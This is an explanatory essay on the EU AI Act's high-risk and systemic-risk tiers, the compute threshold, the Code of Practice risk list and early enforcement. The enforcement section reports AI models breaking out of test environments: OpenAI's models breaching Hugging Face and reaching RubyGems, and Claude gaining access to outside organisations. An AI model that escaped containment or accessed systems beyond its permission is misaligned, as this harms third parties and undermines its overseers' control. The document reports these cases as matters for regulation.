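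The Omnibus delayed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin once standards and other support were ready, and by these dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council made the dates fixed instead.

The official reason, that standards and national authorities were late, is well founded. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in 2023 to deliver by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. A company can comply with the law without standards, but one that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements. Without them, each provider must work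 out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means.

Critics see the delay as part of a wider retreat under pressure from industry. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions attacked the whole Omnibus package, which also proposed changes to data protection law, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The late standards explain the postponement well, but not the permanent changes made at the same time.

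One of these changes narrows the term "safety component". Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift is normally outside the tier, but it falls inside if a fault could open the doors between floors. A product also no longer qualifies if it needs an outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

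The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. A warehouse robot's obstacle detection will therefore come under machinery law, while software that rates the warehouse's workers remains an Annex III system. The Commission may also exempt other products from individual AI Act duties if the laws covering those products protect people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

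The relief for systems already on sale could matter more to the public. A high-risk system that was on the market before the requirements began to apply to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This rule existed in 2024, but postponing the requirements also moved the cut-off date. The European Parliament and Council also clarified that one unit sold before the cut-off covers later units of the same type and model. If the company with the ranking tool makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to new customers without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

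The rule gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes. Software vendors update their products often, so the relief may be brief for most of them, depending on which updates the authorities treat as significant.

### The draft guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission released a draft on 19 May and accepted comments until 23 July. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

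The law firm Wilson Sonsini, on its blog WSGR Data Advisor, concludes from more than 130 pages of examples in the draft guidelines that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk tier broadly. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) adds that the exit from that tier could be narrower than many providers expect. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider may therefore classify its system differently, but it would have to defend that choice to a regulator that will probably start from the Commission's examples.

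## General-purpose models and the systemic-risk tier

The Commission's 2021 proposal left out general-purpose models because they have no single purpose. A company that turned such a model into a hiring tool would have had all the high-risk duties, and the model's developer would have had none. Yet often only the developer knows what was in the training data, and only the developer can retrain the model.

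### How the rules came about

The governments tried to fill this gap first. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested leaving general-purpose AI outside the Act unless someone gave it a listed use. France reversed this after taking over the chair in 2022. The Council's position of December 2022, adopted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and left the details to the Commission. A provider could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

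Parliament went further in June 2023 with rules for "foundation models", its term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Whatever the model's size, its provider would have had to check the training data, register the model and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

Companies lobbied against both approaches. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, according to documents that *Time* obtained. In June 2023 executives from more than 150 companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than models. One of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. But the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit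 that works on extreme risks from technology, had been urging the EU since 2021 to cover general-purpose systems.

By October 2023 the negotiators were close to agreeing on heavier duties for the most powerful models only. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish a description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology. They also had companies to protect, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Critics replied that small firms cannot repair a flaw in somebody else's model.

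The December 2023 deal gave Parliament binding duties backed by fines. The three governments got light rules for most models, an exemption from some paperwork for open-source models, and a code of practice that developers could use to comply. The duties to assess and reduce risk apply only to models with systemic risk. At the time, GPT-4 was probably above the threshold for that tier, and no European model was. Less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of Parliament who had heard Mistral present itself as Europe's independent alternative.

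### How a model enters the tier

Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the model.

A model can enter the tier in two ways:

- **Compute.** The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk.
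- **Designation.** The Commission can place a smaller model in the tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. It presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Under Article 55, the provider of such a model has four further duties. It must evaluate the model, which includes having testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

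A rule of thumb gives the compute needed for training:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to work out the adjustment. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, 10% below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just above. Later training also counts, so the model trained on 15 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold if its provider used another 1.5 × 10^24 operations for fine-tuning.

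Real models fall on both sides of the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, although V3 competed with the leading models of its time.

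### Compute as a measure of danger

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP may soon cover too many models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice on systemic risk, was written on the assumption that 5 to 15 providers would fall into the tier. In a statement published with the final text in July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise it or add capability tests, and to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

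Better training methods cause the opposite problem. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

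The disclosure is a bigger problem for laws that set the threshold at 10^26, such as California's SB 53, than for the EU's AI Act, which sets it at 10^25. It does not show that any Claude model fell below the EU's threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, even though it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. In the short term, the statement therefore supports the EU's threshold.

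Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A dangerous capability that takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train this year would take 10^25 next year, which is the Act's threshold, and would soon fall below it. Meanwhile, growing budgets would push more ordinary models over the threshold. The Commission can add a small, dangerous model to the systemic-risk tier and remove a large, harmless one, but both take time and staff.

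The threshold's main advantage is that a provider can calculate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities. Ebers, who also criticised the high-risk list, argues that relying on compute means this tier is not truly risk-based. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) would keep a threshold but describe it honestly as a choice about whom to burden. They argue that smaller models can also cause systemic harm, but that lawmakers may still have good reasons to exempt them. They also point out that if the definition is based on the "most advanced" models, a model can lose its systemic-risk status when a better one appears, even though it is as dangerous as before.

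### How the Code of Practice ranked the risks

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not list them. The voluntary Code of Practice lists them, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second, a month later, kept discrimination on the list only if it was large-scale and illegal. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to a list of risks that providers could choose to consider, which also included privacy, child sexual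 abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The third draft contained 2 commitments for all general-purpose models and 16 more for those with systemic risk.

The final Code requires every signatory with a model in the tier to assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes such attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
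- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each of these risks, the provider must define measurable levels of capability and say what safeguards it will need at each level. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

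### The protest over fundamental rights

The third draft angered many of the people who had negotiated the Act. In March 2025, seven current or former members of Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council, wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen. They objected that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they said the negotiators had never intended. They argued that capability and reach determine only which models enter the tier, and that the provider of any model in the tier must assess every kind of systemic risk. In their view, a code cannot narrow a law that Parliament and the Council agreed.

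5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and others supported the negotiators in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They also said that all but one of companies' existing safety frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. They were responding to the argument that the draft made compliance easier because it followed those frameworks.

The drafters had based the change on the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the Act's definition. They reasoned that if small models also discriminate, discrimination is not a risk specific to the most advanced ones. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes their view that such risks, though serious, are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT, the European office of a digital rights group, found gaps in both. A chatbot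 built on an advanced model may not count as a high-risk system, and a company that builds a hiring tool on such a model cannot redesign the model to remove its biases. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read the disputed words. The table applies them to two risks.

| What "specific" would require | Help with biological weapons | Large-scale discrimination |
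|---|---|---|
| Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk | Excluded, because older models pose it too | Excluded for the same reason |
| The most advanced models pose a significantly higher level of this risk | Included if they help attackers much more | Included only where they make it much worse |
| The risk comes from abilities that advanced models have, even if older models share them | Included | Included |

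The strictest reading would defeat the drafters' purpose because it could remove most of the four risks from the list. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that it does not fit the Act, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute. That link would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted. They therefore think the reading that compares risk levels prevails.

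On that reading, the tier can exclude a common harm and include a rarer one. Suppose that old and new models alike give discriminatory answers to 8% of questions about job applicants, while a certain cyberattack succeeds 1% of the time with an old model's help and 5% of the time with a new one's. Only the cyberattack risk is specific to the new model. Sexual deepfakes would probably fall outside the tier too, because older image generators already produce them. The EU dealt with them through the 2026 ban instead.

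Neither side of the dispute is entirely right. The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what Parliament wanted, but the word "specific" is part of the definition of systemic risk, not only of the test for which models count, so the drafters were entitled to use it as a filter. But comparing risk levels means checking each risk separately, so the filter does not justify making a whole class of rights optional in advance. CDT cites research in which larger models processed African-American English better but showed more prejudice against it. If the same holds for the most advanced models, this form of discrimination might meet the drafters' own test.

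The final Code partly provides such a check. Besides the four risks the Code specifies, a signatory must list other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's text gives discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material as examples. The signatory then examines whether each risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. Any risk that qualifies goes through the full assessment.

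Providers therefore have to consider fundamental rights, but they decide whether each risk qualifies, while the four listed risks qualify automatically. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will give much attention to risks outside the list. They also criticise the requirement of an impact on the EU market, because a violation of dignity may have no obvious market impact. They suggest reading "market" broadly enough to include the rights that EU law protects within it.

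### The first enquiries

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The leaders of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

The first serious cases concern loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four listed risks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies were testing their models at the time. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.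 The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU.

Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December the Commission had opened none and was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. OpenAI may face further trouble over its duty to report incidents. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the company did not submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

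### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

The word "sole" makes Article 2(6) hard to use for a model that a company also intends to sell. The company has a better argument under Article 2(8) if the model was still unreleased. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and a model that leaves a simulation by accident does not clearly fit that definition. But Article 2(8) does not apply if the model was already on sale when the test took place.

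The Commission told Soares that providers' duties cover a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code supports this view, since its signatories, including both companies, promise to assess risks during development as well. Recital 97 also supports it. The recital exempts providers from their duties for models used in purely internal processes only if, among other conditions, the use does not affect people's rights, and a breach of another organisation's systems could well affect those rights.

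The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation built around the sale of products. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these orders achieve little when nobody outside the company can use the model. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

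Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that companies may permanently keep a model for their own use, for instance to help develop its successors. The paper treats it as an open question whether the Act applies to such models, and sets out ways to read the Act's provisions together so that they cover at least some of them. If the Act's exemptions apply to these models, a company could keep its most capable model outside the systemic-risk tier by never releasing it.
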